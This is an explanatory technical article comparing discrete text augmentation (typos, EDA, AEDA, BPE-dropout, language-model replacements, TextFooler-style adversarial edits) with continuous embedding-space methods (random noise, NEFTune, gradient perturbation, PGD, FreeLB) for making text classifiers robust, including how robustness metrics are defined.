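# Data augmentation for robustness in text models: discrete noise and continuous embedding-space augmentation compared

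## What are discrete and continuous augmentation, and how is robustness measured?

Data augmentation adds altered copies of existing examples to a model's training data. Engineers use it with text models partly to make up for scarce data and partly to improve robustness, meaning that the model's output stays correct when the input contains typos, lacks a word, or has been deliberately edited to fool the model. Discrete augmentation alters the text itself, while continuous augmentation alters the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter, 2021) sorts more than a hundred methods into the same two categories, which it calls data space and feature space.

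### From a sentence to a prediction

Suppose a bank runs a classifier, a model that assigns each message to one of a fixed set of categories, and a customer writes "reactivate my card". The correct category is the example's label. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually stay whole, so this message becomes three tokens. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that it learned during training. Further layers combine the embeddings into new lists of numbers, or vectors, and the last layer turns these into a probability for every label. If *x* is the text, *E(x)* its embeddings and *f* the rest of the model, the prediction is *f(E(x))*.

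Discrete augmentation changes characters or words before the tokenizer runs. Continuous augmentation shifts the embeddings after the lookup or alters the vectors that later layers produce.

A small edit to a text can substantially change the model's input. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) gives the example of "card", a single token that splits into "c" and "rd" when the "a" is dropped. A misspelt "reactivate" became "react", "via" and "te". Each fragment has its own embedding, which may have little relation to the original word, and all the later tokens shift position. Deleting a whole word disrupts the sequence less because the remaining tokens stay intact. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) found that, across five tokenizer families, substituting one character disturbed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting one word disturbed 1.0 to 1.7.

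A shifted embedding generally matches no token in the vocabulary, so, as *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (Pluščec and Šnajder, 2023) notes, nobody can turn the altered example back into text and read it. Continuous augmentation also requires access to the model's internals, whereas discrete augmentation requires only the ability to edit a training file.

### Three training objectives

Training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, so as to reduce a loss: a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The ordinary objective is the average loss over the *n* training examples,

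$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, and $x_i$ may stand for either the text or its embeddings. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, describe the weakness of this objective. It checks the model at *n* points and nowhere else, so a large network can satisfy it by memorising those points while behaving badly right beside them.

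Augmentation replaces the loss at each point with an average over random changes to it:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim \nu(x_i)}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $\nu(x_i)$ is the rule for generating the changes, for instance "delete each word with probability one in ten", and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the altered inputs it produces. In practice, training draws a few altered copies instead of computing the full average. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, already treated it as well known that adding noise to a network's inputs can improve its performance on new data, and analysed the noise as a form of regularisation, an extra penalty term in the training error. For a linear model with squared error, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of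 Robust Supervised Learning*, derive that Gaussian noise of variance σ² adds σ² times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. This penalty discourages large weights, which make the output sensitive to small changes in the input.

Adversarial training puts the worst change in the place of the average one:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\tilde{x}\in S(x_i)} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, y_i\big).$$

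The set $S(x_i)$ contains every version of the input $x_i$ that an attacker may use. For text, it might be the finite list of all versions with one character changed. For embeddings, it is usually every point within a distance ε of the original, called the perturbation radius. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) applied this formula to image classifiers. The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, while the defender tries to solve the outer minimization. If the worst-case loss on an example is close to zero, no allowed change can fool the model on that example. Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large network, so training approximates it, most often with the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small shift raises the loss fastest.

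Suppose a sentence has five allowed variants, and the model's losses on them are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.4. If random augmentation samples the variants with equal probability, training tries to reduce their average loss, 0.4, whereas adversarial training tries to reduce only the highest loss, 1.4.

Adversarial training came to text from computer vision, where researchers had found that changes to pixels too small for a person to see could flip a classifier's answer. Words are discrete and cannot be changed by such small amounts, so *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) perturbs their embeddings instead. The paper proposes the method only as a regulariser to make the classifier more accurate on ordinary text, not as a defence, because an attacker types words and presumably has no access to the embedding layer. It leaves open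 whether training on shifted embeddings also protects against changed words.

### Two separate distinctions

Augmentation can change either the text or its embedding vectors, and the change can be chosen at random or adversarially. These two choices are independent, and Cohen and colleagues compared methods from all four combinations. EDA (Easy Data Augmentation) edits words at random. NEFTune adds random noise to embeddings, and FreeLB uses gradients to push embeddings towards higher loss. Cohen and colleagues' own method, SDBN-p, uses a language model to write several variants of each training text in advance. On each pass through the data, the model being trained uses whichever variant currently has the highest loss.

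| | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| **Text (discrete)** | EDA | SDBN-p |
| **Vectors (continuous)** | NEFTune | FreeLB |

Mixup is a further continuous method, and it needs two examples instead of one. Zhang and colleagues defined it by

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j,$$

with the weight λ drawn at random between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.7, a message about a lost card blended with one about exchange rates gets a label that is 70% "lost card" and 30% "exchange rate". Words have no average, so a text model has to do the blending among embeddings or later vectors. Mixup belongs on the random side, since chance picks both the partner and the weight. It can also be stacked with a worst-case method: in the scheme of Hanselle and colleagues, mixup changes the collection of examples from which training starts, and the adversary then acts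 on that collection.

Many published comparisons vary both the type of augmentation (discrete or continuous) and how the noise is chosen (random or adversarial), which is the main reason they are easy to misread. EDA and FreeLB, for example, differ in both. Cohen and colleagues trained a model on 200 examples of questions about tweets and tested it on text with deleted characters. EDA scored 53.1 and FreeLB 60.6 on F1, which measures overlap with the reference answer on a scale up to 100. NEFTune, which works on vectors like FreeLB but uses random noise, scored 55.1, so most of the gap in this test seems to be associated with the adversarial search. This interpretation is tentative because the methods also differ in other details.

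Miyato and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on film reviews, perturbing the embeddings in both conditions and changing only the direction, from adversarial to random. Every adversarial version made fewer errors than every random version. The researchers explain that a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so it hardly changes the loss. However, they measured errors on unaltered reviews, so the result supports adversarial training as a regulariser but is not direct evidence of robustness to altered text.

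### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right after the texts are altered. Robust accuracy means little unless the type of alteration is stated, because a model that handles typos can still fail when words are replaced with synonyms.

Under the strict definition of robust accuracy in *Robust Encodings* (2020), a sentence counts as correct only if the model is right on every allowed variant of it. The number of variants grows exponentially with sentence length. Ten words with five permitted forms each give 5¹⁰ variants, or almost ten million. Most researchers therefore run one attack and report accuracy on the variants it finds. This figure can overestimate strict robust accuracy but never underestimate it, because the attack may miss a variant that fools the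 model. It also depends on whether the researchers run a new search against each model or reuse one fixed set of altered texts.

Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. For classifiers, the usual formula, which *SemRoDe* (2024) gives, excludes texts that the model got wrong before the attack. Robust accuracy divides by all the texts, so the two figures do not add up to 100% and can rank models differently. The table shows this with invented results for three models on the same 1,000 texts.

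| Invented example | Right before attack | Right after attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 940 | 376 | 94.0% | 37.6% | 60% |
| Method A | 900 | 630 | 90.0% | 63.0% | 30% |
| Method B | 700 | 560 | 70.0% | 56.0% | 20% |

Method A loses four points of clean accuracy and gains more than 25 points of robust accuracy. Method B has the lowest attack success rate but gets fewer altered texts right than Method A does. Its attack success rate is low partly because it gets fewer texts right before the attack, which leaves fewer correct answers for the attack to change.

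Training for robustness can lower accuracy on clean text. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), robust training of a small network on film reviews raised its accuracy under attack but lowered its clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that any loss of clean accuracy may be too much where attacks are unlikely and errors under attack would do little harm.

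*DecisionRobust* (2026) gives two versions of attack success rate. One counts a text as broken if any of the attacker's candidates fools the model, and the other counts every candidate separately. If one in ten candidates for each text fools the model, the first rate is 100% and the second is 10%. Attackers of large language models often want a particular output, such as an answer the model should refuse to give, and an attack then succeeds only if it produces that output.

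### The assumption that the label survives

The augmented and adversarial objectives both keep the old label $y_i$ on the new input. This assumption, called label preservation, often fails in text. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a slight rotation. Bayer and colleagues observe that swapping one name for another in a film review usually preserves the sentiment, but a randomly added "not" can invert it. They call the probability that a method preserves the label its "safety". Safer methods do not always improve models more. Pluščec and Šnajder report that randomly swapping and deleting words, which can change the label, improved models more than replacing words with synonyms or inserting them.

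Adversarial search relies more heavily than random noise on the assumption that edits preserve the label. With random noise, a rare bad edit has little effect on the average loss, but adversarial search selects the edit with the highest loss, which can be the bad one. Suppose the allowed edits of "the film was good" include "the film was not good", still labeled "positive". A model that handles negation correctly has its highest loss on that variant, and training on it would teach the model to ignore "not".

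Continuous methods have the same problem, but it is harder to see. They assume that every point within ε of an embedding should have the same label, but neighbours in embedding space can have opposite meanings. In the film-review model that Miyato and colleagues trained without perturbations, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good". Mixup avoids this assumption by changing the label along with the input, but it assumes that a blend of two inputs should have the same blend of their labels.

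Labels that no longer fit the edited text distort testing as well as training. If an edit changes what a sentence means, the model is right to change its answer, but the usual attack success rate still counts the attack as successful. *DecisionRobust* therefore adds a label-consistent rate, which counts an attack only if the altered text passes a check that its label still holds. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) recalculated success rates to account for altered labels and for attacks that a detector would catch. For one attack on the language model GPT2-XL, in a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the rate fell from 94.9% to 6%.

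## How does discrete augmentation change characters and words?

Some discrete augmentation programs edit text at random. Others imitate typing or scanning errors, use a language model to find a word that fits, or search for an edit that makes a particular model fail.

### Typos, misspellings and scanning errors

Four edits account for most simple typos. Deletion turns "whale" into "whle", insertion into "wxhale", substitution into "whalz", and swapping two neighbouring letters into "wahle". Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues trained translation systems on a mixture of all four in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019). Each word had a 60% chance of staying unchanged and a 10% chance of receiving each edit, so a 20-word sentence would contain about eight misspelt words. Their program drew new errors on every pass through the training data.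 Earlier typo generators had concentrated on substitutions and swaps. Karpukhin and colleagues added deletion and insertion because these change a word's length and shift its remaining letters, which disrupts models that recognise fixed sequences of letters.

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, built harsher noise generators. One shuffles all the letters of a word except the first and last ("noise" becomes "nisoe"), and another shuffles every letter ("iones"). A third imitates a typing slip by replacing one letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard ("noide").

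They also collected real misspellings into look-up tables. The French table came from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history and covered 65,156 words, with an average of 2.7 misspellings each. The Czech table came from essays by non-native speakers. The program replaces every word that has an entry with one of its recorded misspellings, chosen at random. Even replacements from the German table, which had only 1,344 words, changed more than a third of the words in the training text. Real errors include wrong accents, confused homophones and wrong grammatical endings, which random letter edits rarely produce. For English, Coulombe (2018), in *Text Data Augmentation Made Simple By Leveraging NLP Cloud APIs*, used a list of common misspellings from the publisher of the Oxford Dictionaries. Karpukhin and colleagues used real misspellings only for testing, partly because collecting them for each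 language takes a lot of work and partly because people's mistakes vary between groups and over time.

Optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns a scanned page into text, confuses characters with similar shapes. It may read "I" as "1" or a comma as a full stop. *NAT* (2020) therefore replaces uniform random noise with a confusion matrix, a table giving the probability that the software reads one character as another. *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation* (2021) builds such a table for tokens by aligning clean texts with their scanned versions and counting how often each token was read as each other token.

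Engineers who lack paired texts can estimate which characters get confused from how they look in fonts. *Advancing Post-OCR Correction* (2024) draws every character as an image and measures how alike the images are. For each chunk of text, the program picks an error rate *p* up to 15%, replaces each character with probability 5*p*/7, and then deletes each with probability *p*/7. At *p* = 14%, it replaces one character in ten and deletes one in fifty.

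The choice of noise can determine whether training helps. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) trained the same correction model twice on the same corpus, changing only the noise. The model trained on confusions between look-alike characters reduced character errors in the study's gold test set by 15.1%, while the one trained on random noise increased them by 7.1%. A correction model must output every character, so mismatched noise may harm it more than it would harm a classifier.

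### Easy Data Augmentation

The best-known recipe for editing whole words is Easy Data Augmentation, or EDA, which Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, designed for text classifiers with little training data. To make one new copy of a sentence, the program picks one of four operations at random:

1. Synonym replacement: choose *n* words, ignoring stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), and replace each with a random synonym.
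2. Random insertion: take a synonym of a random word that is not a stop word and insert it anywhere in the sentence. Do this *n* times.
3. Random swap: choose two words and exchange their positions. Do this *n* times.
4. Random deletion: delete each word with probability *p*.

The number of changes grows with the length of the sentence, because a long sentence can absorb more edits before its label stops fitting. If the sentence has *l* words and α is the chosen rate of change, then

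$$n = \alpha l, \qquad p = \alpha.$$

At α = 0.1, a 13-word sentence gets about one change and a 50-word review gets five. Wei and Zou recommend making more copies of each sentence when the training set is small, because models memorise small sets more easily. On larger sets, they found no benefit from more than four copies per sentence.

| Original sentences | Rate α | Copies per sentence | Training set with copies |
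|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 16 | 8,500 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 8 | 18,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 4 | 25,000 |
| More | 0.1 | 4 | five times the original |

Wei and Zou demonstrate the operations on a line from a film review: "A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life." Random deletion removes "comedy", "played" and "back", leaving "A sad, superior human out on the roads of life". Random swap changes "on the back roads of life" to "on roads back the of life". Neither result is good English, but the method only requires that the label still fits.

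The synonyms come from WordNet, a database in which lexicographers grouped English words by meaning. When a word has several meanings, the program may pick a synonym for the wrong one. In Wei and Zou's example, "back roads" becomes "backward road". Coulombe reduces this risk by comparing the surrounding words with WordNet's definitions and examples for each sense. Coulombe also notes that replacing a word with a more general one ("tulip" with "flower") usually preserves the meaning, while replacing it with a more specific one usually does not. According to Coulombe, verbs are the hardest words to replace because other parts of the sentence depend on them.

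*Probabilistic Linguistic Knowledge and Token-level Text Augmentation* (2023) revised the recipe to prevent duplicates, which the original can produce when, for instance, a second swap undoes the first or a word has no synonym. The revision also adds a fifth operation, which combines two to four of the others. Bayer and colleagues describe two cruder word edits, one that replaces random words with an underscore and one that replaces them with other random words.

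### Changing only punctuation or token boundaries

AEDA (An Easier Data Augmentation) only inserts punctuation. Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021) argue that EDA's deletions and substitutions can remove information the classifier needs. AEDA picks a random number of marks, from one up to a third of the number of words in the sentence, and inserts each at a random position. Each mark is chosen at random from six (full stop, comma, colon, semicolon, question mark and exclamation mark). The film-review line has 13 words, so it can receive up to four marks. One result ends "on the back roads; of life;." All the words remain in their original order, and only their positions shift.

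BPE-dropout varies how the tokenizer splits each word and leaves the text itself unchanged, including the punctuation. Byte pair encoding (BPE), a common tokenization method, starts from single characters. It repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large text, merges the pair into a new token, and records the merge in a ranked table. To split a new word, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and repeatedly applies the highest-ranked merge available until none is left. Standard BPE therefore always splits a given word the same way.

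*BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) made this procedure random. At each step, the tokenizer discards each available merge with probability *p* and applies the highest-ranked merge that remains, stopping when none does. Standard BPE keeps "unrelated" whole, but BPE-dropout may split it into "un", "relat" and "ed", or into "u", "n", "relate" and "d". Setting *p* to 0 gives ordinary BPE, and setting it to 1 leaves single characters. Provilkov and colleagues usually trained with *p* = 0.1, which made sentences about 1.25 times as long in tokens, and used ordinary BPE after training. For Chinese and Japanese, they needed *p* = 0.6 to get the same increase in length. Much higher values ruined the translations because the splits in training no longer resembled those the model received after training.

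BPE-dropout leaves the text unchanged, so it cannot make a label wrong. It is relevant to robustness because a typo also breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments, as with "card" in the bank customer's message. *MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022) adapts the idea to WordPiece, a tokenizer that looks for the longest matching vocabulary entry, by randomly removing entries during the search. Many experiments on text robustness use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and BERT uses WordPiece.

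### Replacements from a language model

Few words have exact synonyms, which limits the variety a thesaurus can provide, so Kobayashi (2018) used a language model in *Contextual Augmentation* to predict a word from the words on both sides of it. In "the actors are fantastic", WordNet offers "thespian" and "player" for "actor". A language model can also suggest "movies", "stories" or "songs", which change the meaning but keep the review positive. The program samples from the model's probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely word, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones.

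The same freedom can reverse the sentence's meaning when the program replaces "fantastic". "Terrible" fits the grammar as well as "entertaining" does, and the model often gives both a high probability. Kobayashi addressed this by feeding the label into the language model along with the sentence. The model then predicted "funny", "honest", "good" and "entertaining" for the label "positive", and "tired", "forgettable", "bad" and "dull" for "negative".

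*Conditional BERT Contextual Augmentation* (2018) applies this remedy to BERT, a masked language model trained largely by filling in hidden words. The method first trains BERT further on the labelled sentences, with the label as an extra input. It then hides a few random words in each sentence, has BERT fill the gaps with words that suit the label, and adds the new sentences to the training set. Bayer and colleagues warn that with very few labelled sentences, the adapted model may still produce text that contradicts the label.

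The table shows how the methods described so far change Kobayashi's sentence, which is labelled "positive". The replacements "terrible", "entertaining" and "no" come from Kobayashi, and the other outputs are invented.

| Method | Output | Does "positive" still fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Character deletion | The actors are fantasic | Yes |
| Keyboard typo | The actots are fantastic | Yes |
| Synonym replacement | The players are fantastic | Yes |
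| Random insertion | The actors player are fantastic | Yes |
| Random swap | The fantastic are actors | Yes, though the sentence is garbled |
| Random deletion | The actors are | No, the opinion is gone |
| AEDA | The actors; are fantastic | Yes |
| BPE-dropout | The same text, with "fantastic" split into "fan", "tas" and "tic" | Yes |
| Language model without the label | The actors are terrible | No |
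| Language model without the label | No actors are fantastic | No |
| Language model given "positive" | The actors are entertaining | Yes |

Random deletion did damage here because it removed the one word that carried the opinion. In a longer review, other words would probably have preserved the label. Swapping words is riskier when a sentence contains a negation. Bayer and colleagues give an example in which "not" moves from the description of the film to that of the popcorn, reversing the verdict on both.

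### Searching for edits that fool the model

Adversarial data augmentation chooses its edits by testing them on a trained model. TextFooler, an attack by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, shows how this works. It needs only the model's predictions and confidence scores, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Rank the words by influence. The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. If $F_y(x)$ is that confidence for the full text and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word *i*, the basic score is $I_i = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i})$. A word gets a higher score if deleting it flips the prediction. The program then removes stop words from the list.
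2. Find substitutes for the most influential word. The program takes up to 50 of its nearest neighbours among word embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
3. Discard unsuitable substitutes. A substitute must be the same part of speech, and a separate model must judge the new sentence similar enough in meaning to the old one.
4. Try the rest on the model. If any of them flips the prediction, the program keeps the one whose sentence is closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.
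5. Add each successful sentence to the training set with its original label, and train the model again.

TextFooler flipped a classifier's verdict on a negative film review by changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". The attack depends heavily on how it ranks words for replacement. It reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, but when Jin and colleagues chose the same share of words at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

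The filters in step 3 miss some bad substitutions. Human judges gave the original and altered film reviews the same label 92% of the time. They did so for 85% of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. Replacing "kid" with "girl" is harmless in most reviews, but "a girl is running" no longer follows from a sentence about a kid.

Other attacks follow the same procedure but draw their substitutes from other sources. PWWS (Probability Weighted Word Saliency) uses WordNet, and BERT-Attack takes 48 suggestions from BERT, according to *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021). The search also works on letters. Bayer and colleagues reproduce a case in which changing "mood" to "mooP" changed a news item's classification from "World" to "Sci/Tech". *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues,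 2020) combines 16 published attacks in one software package, with modules for training on the results.

### Generating the examples once or repeatedly

Jin and colleagues ran their attack once, against an already trained BERT model, and then trained a new model on the enlarged set. This method is simple, but its examples target the old model's weaknesses. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Better Robustness by More Coverage* that such examples lose much of their effect even on a model that differs only in its training seed. A model can therefore learn to handle the stored examples while remaining vulnerable to new attacks.

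The alternative is to attack the model again as it learns. Image researchers do this for every small batch of training data, but text attacks are too slow for that. TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries to the model per film review of about 20 words, and 1,134 per review of about 215. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, developed a faster procedure called A2T (Attacking to Training), which makes new examples once per epoch.

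A2T first trains for one epoch on unaltered text. Before each of the next three epochs, it shuffles the training set and attacks the current model on one text after another, skipping failures, until the number of successful examples equals 20% of the set. The model then trains on the original and altered texts together, with equal weight on the two losses. Yoo and Qi found no gain in robustness from shares larger than 20% on film reviews.

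Much of the time A2T saves comes from how it ranks words. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every word's embedding in a single pass and ranks the words by gradient size, rather than deleting them one at a time. The embeddings only guide the search, and the edits are still word substitutions. A2T also uses a smaller model to check that the edits preserve the meaning. Attacking 1,000 long film reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler. At those speeds, attacking 4,000 reviews before an epoch would take almost seven hours instead of nineteen.

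SDBN-p, the method of Cohen and colleagues, falls between the two approaches because its variants stay fixed but the choice among them changes during training.

### Methods in use in 2026

Wei and Zou thought researchers would soon find better methods than EDA that were just as easy to use, and did not expect it to become the standard. Cohen and colleagues still used it as a baseline in 2026. Simulated scanning errors are also still in use, for example in the Uzbek correction model, where the noise matches a known source of errors.

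Language models now rewrite whole sentences as well as single words. An early way to paraphrase a sentence was to translate it into another language and back. Coulombe did this with Google's translation service and rejected results that were identical to the original or differed too much in length. Bayer and colleagues describe two later methods. Researchers trained GPT-2, a text generator OpenAI released in 2019, on labelled examples and used a classifier to discard outputs that did not match their labels. With the much larger GPT-3, they put a few labelled examples into the prompt and asked for more. SDBN-p also uses rewriting, but to find difficult variants, whereas most of the earlier methods were meant only to enlarge the training set.

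### The coverage problem

All these methods produce only a tiny sample of the possible variants. If a sentence has *N* words and each has *M* possible substitutes, every position offers *M* + 1 choices, including the original word. Yoo and Qi give the number of altered versions as

$$(M+1)^N - 1.$$

A 20-word sentence with five substitutes for each word has 6²⁰ − 1, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, altered versions. A computer testing a thousand per second would need more than 100,000 years to test them all. EDA makes at most 16 altered copies of the sentence under the recommended settings, and A2T adds at most one in each of its three adversarial epochs.

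The formula somewhat overstates the problem, because many of those variants would change the sentence's meaning. If the attacker can change at most two words, the sentence has 4,850 variants: 100 with one change and 4,750 with two. But a training set of 8,500 such sentences would still have about 41 million variants. A model doesn't need to train on every variant, however, since training on some substitutions may help it handle others.

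Si and colleagues think a shortage of examples is a main reason adversarial data augmentation protects models less than its users hope. They kept the discrete examples and added mixup, which creates intermediate points that editing words could not produce.

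## How does continuous augmentation perturb or blend embeddings?

Continuous augmentation can train a model on any point between token embeddings, whereas word edits are limited to the embeddings of existing tokens. Its methods differ mainly in how they choose the point. Some shift the embeddings at random, some follow the gradient towards a higher loss, and others average the vectors of two texts. All of them apply only during training, and afterwards the model uses its ordinary embeddings unchanged.

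### Random noise on word vectors

Zhang and Yang (2018), in *Word Embedding Perturbation for Sentence Classification*, compared several kinds of noise on small classifiers in which each word had an embedding of 300 numbers. Their Gaussian noise multiplies every number by a random factor close to one:

$$\tilde{X} = X \odot e, \qquad e \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \sigma^2).$$

Here *X* is a table with one row of numbers for each word, *e* is a table of the same size, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. With σ = 0.1, about two thirds of the factors fall between 0.9 and 1.1, so an entry of 0.50 usually ends up between 0.45 and 0.55. The size of the shift depends on the entry, so an entry of zero stays at zero.

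Bernoulli noise is cruder. It keeps each number with probability *p* and sets the rest to zero:

$$\tilde{X} = \frac{1}{p}\, X \odot e, \qquad e \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p).$$

With *p* = 0.8, the embedding (0.4, −0.2, 0.8, 0.6) might become (0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.75). Dividing the remaining entries by *p* keeps each entry at its original value on average. Engineers call this operation dropout and routinely use it to reduce overfitting, a model's tendency to memorise its training examples. BERT has a built-in dropout layer, so a BERT baseline described as unaugmented has usually been trained on noisy vectors. In *DropMix*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed this layer to get a baseline without noise.

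Zhang and Yang also dropped larger blocks. Word dropout replaces a random word's whole embedding with the one for "unknown word", which amounts to a discrete edit. Semantic dropout deletes the same dimension from the embedding of every word in the sentence, assuming that different dimensions may carry different aspects of meaning.

### NEFTune

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, applied random noise to large language models during fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller dataset. Their datasets paired instructions with good responses, and their aim was better answers to ordinary instructions, not resistance to altered ones. Each training step runs as follows:

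1. Look up the embeddings of the *L* tokens in the text, each a list of *d* numbers.
2. Draw *L* × *d* random numbers *u*, uniformly between −1 and 1.
3. Scale them and add them to the embeddings:

$$\tilde{X} = X + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\, u.$$

4. Compute the loss with the original target text and update the model as usual.

The engineer chooses α, and Jain and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 15. For a text of 64 tokens in a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, √(*Ld*) is 512. At α = 5 the scale is 5/512, or about 0.0098, so no number in an embedding changes by more than that.

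The square root keeps the total amount of noise constant regardless of text length. A uniform draw between −1 and 1 has an average square of 1/3, so all *Ld* draws together form a vector of length about √(*Ld*/3). After scaling, the length is about α/√3, or 2.9 at α = 5. This moves each embedding by about 0.36 in a 64-token text and 0.18 in a 256-token text, so tokens in longer texts get less noise. Jain and colleagues got slightly worse results with Gaussian noise than with uniform noise.

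### A single step along the gradient

Random noise ignores the model's weaknesses. Miyato and colleagues instead compute the gradient *g* of the loss with respect to the embeddings and move a distance ε in that direction:

$$r = \epsilon\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_X\, \ell\big(f_\theta(X), y\big).$$

For example, if an embedding is (1.0, 0.5), its loss gradient is (3, 4), and the perturbation has length ε = 0.1, then the gradient has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). The shift is therefore (0.06, 0.08), which moves the embedding to (1.06, 0.58). If the loss were linear, it would rise by ε times the gradient's length, or 0.5. A step of the same length at a right angle to the gradient, (−0.08, 0.06), would leave the loss unchanged.

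In a real model, a random step is nearly at a right angle to the gradient. The film reviews that Miyato and colleagues used averaged 239 words, and each word was represented by 256 numbers, so an average review had about 61,000 numbers. At that size, a random step typically changes the loss by about 1/250 as much as a gradient step of the same length, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

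The formula treats all the embeddings of a text as one long vector, so the radius ε limits the total shift, and words with larger gradients receive more of it. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus the loss at the shifted embeddings, treating the shift as a constant while updating the parameters.

A second version, virtual adversarial training, needs no labels, so Miyato and colleagues could use 50,000 unlabelled film reviews alongside 25,000 labelled ones. It looks for the shift that most changes the model's own prediction, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ. The divergence is at its minimum at the unshifted text, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction. The method therefore adds a tiny random vector, computes the gradient at that point, and takes a step of length ε in the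 resulting direction. Training then pulls the prediction at the shifted point towards the original prediction.

### Projected gradient descent

The single step assumes that the gradient keeps its direction over the whole distance. In a deep network it may turn along the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\!\left(\delta_t + \eta\, \frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t \rVert}\right).$$

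Here δ is the shift so far, η the step size, and $g_t$ the gradient at the current point. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ shrinks the shift to length ε if it is longer than that and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

Suppose η = 0.08 in the earlier example. The first step gives a shift of (0.048, 0.064). If the gradient at the new point is (4, 3), the second step adds (0.064, 0.048), for a total of (0.112, 0.112). That shift has length 0.158, so the projection shrinks it to (0.071, 0.071). The embedding ends at about (1.071, 0.571). It moves as far as in the single-step method, but in a direction that reflects the change in the gradient after the first step.

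*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD arguably the most widely used attack of its kind and describes the variant commonly used on images. This variant uses only the sign of each gradient entry and limits the change to each number separately. With ε = 0.1, one full step would move the example embedding to (1.1, 0.6).

PGD only approximates the worst shift, but the approximation can be good. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) started the search from 100 random points around texts given to RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, and reached almost the same loss each time. They used 2,000 steps for these searches but only two or three in training, because every step requires a run through the network.

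### FreeLB

Each PGD step needs a forward pass, which computes the loss, and a backward pass, which computes gradients. The backward pass can supply the gradient for the model's parameters at almost no extra cost, but ordinary PGD training discards it until the search is over. FreeLB ("free large-batch") keeps it:

1. Draw a small random shift for the text's embeddings.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass at the shifted point, obtaining gradients for both the parameters and the embeddings.
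3. Add 1/*K* of the parameter gradient to a running total. Use the embedding gradient to move the shift one PGD step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been *K* rounds, then update the parameters once with the total.

The model thus trains on *K* shifted copies of each text, as if the batch were *K* times larger. An earlier method, FreeAT, updated the parameters after every step. Zhu and colleagues objected that each shift then targets a model that has already changed.

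| Method | Forward–backward passes per update | With *K* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 |
| Random noise, including NEFTune | 1 | 1 |
| Single gradient step | 2 | 2 |
| PGD with *K* steps | *K* + 1 | 4 |
| FreeLB with *K* steps | *K* | 3 |

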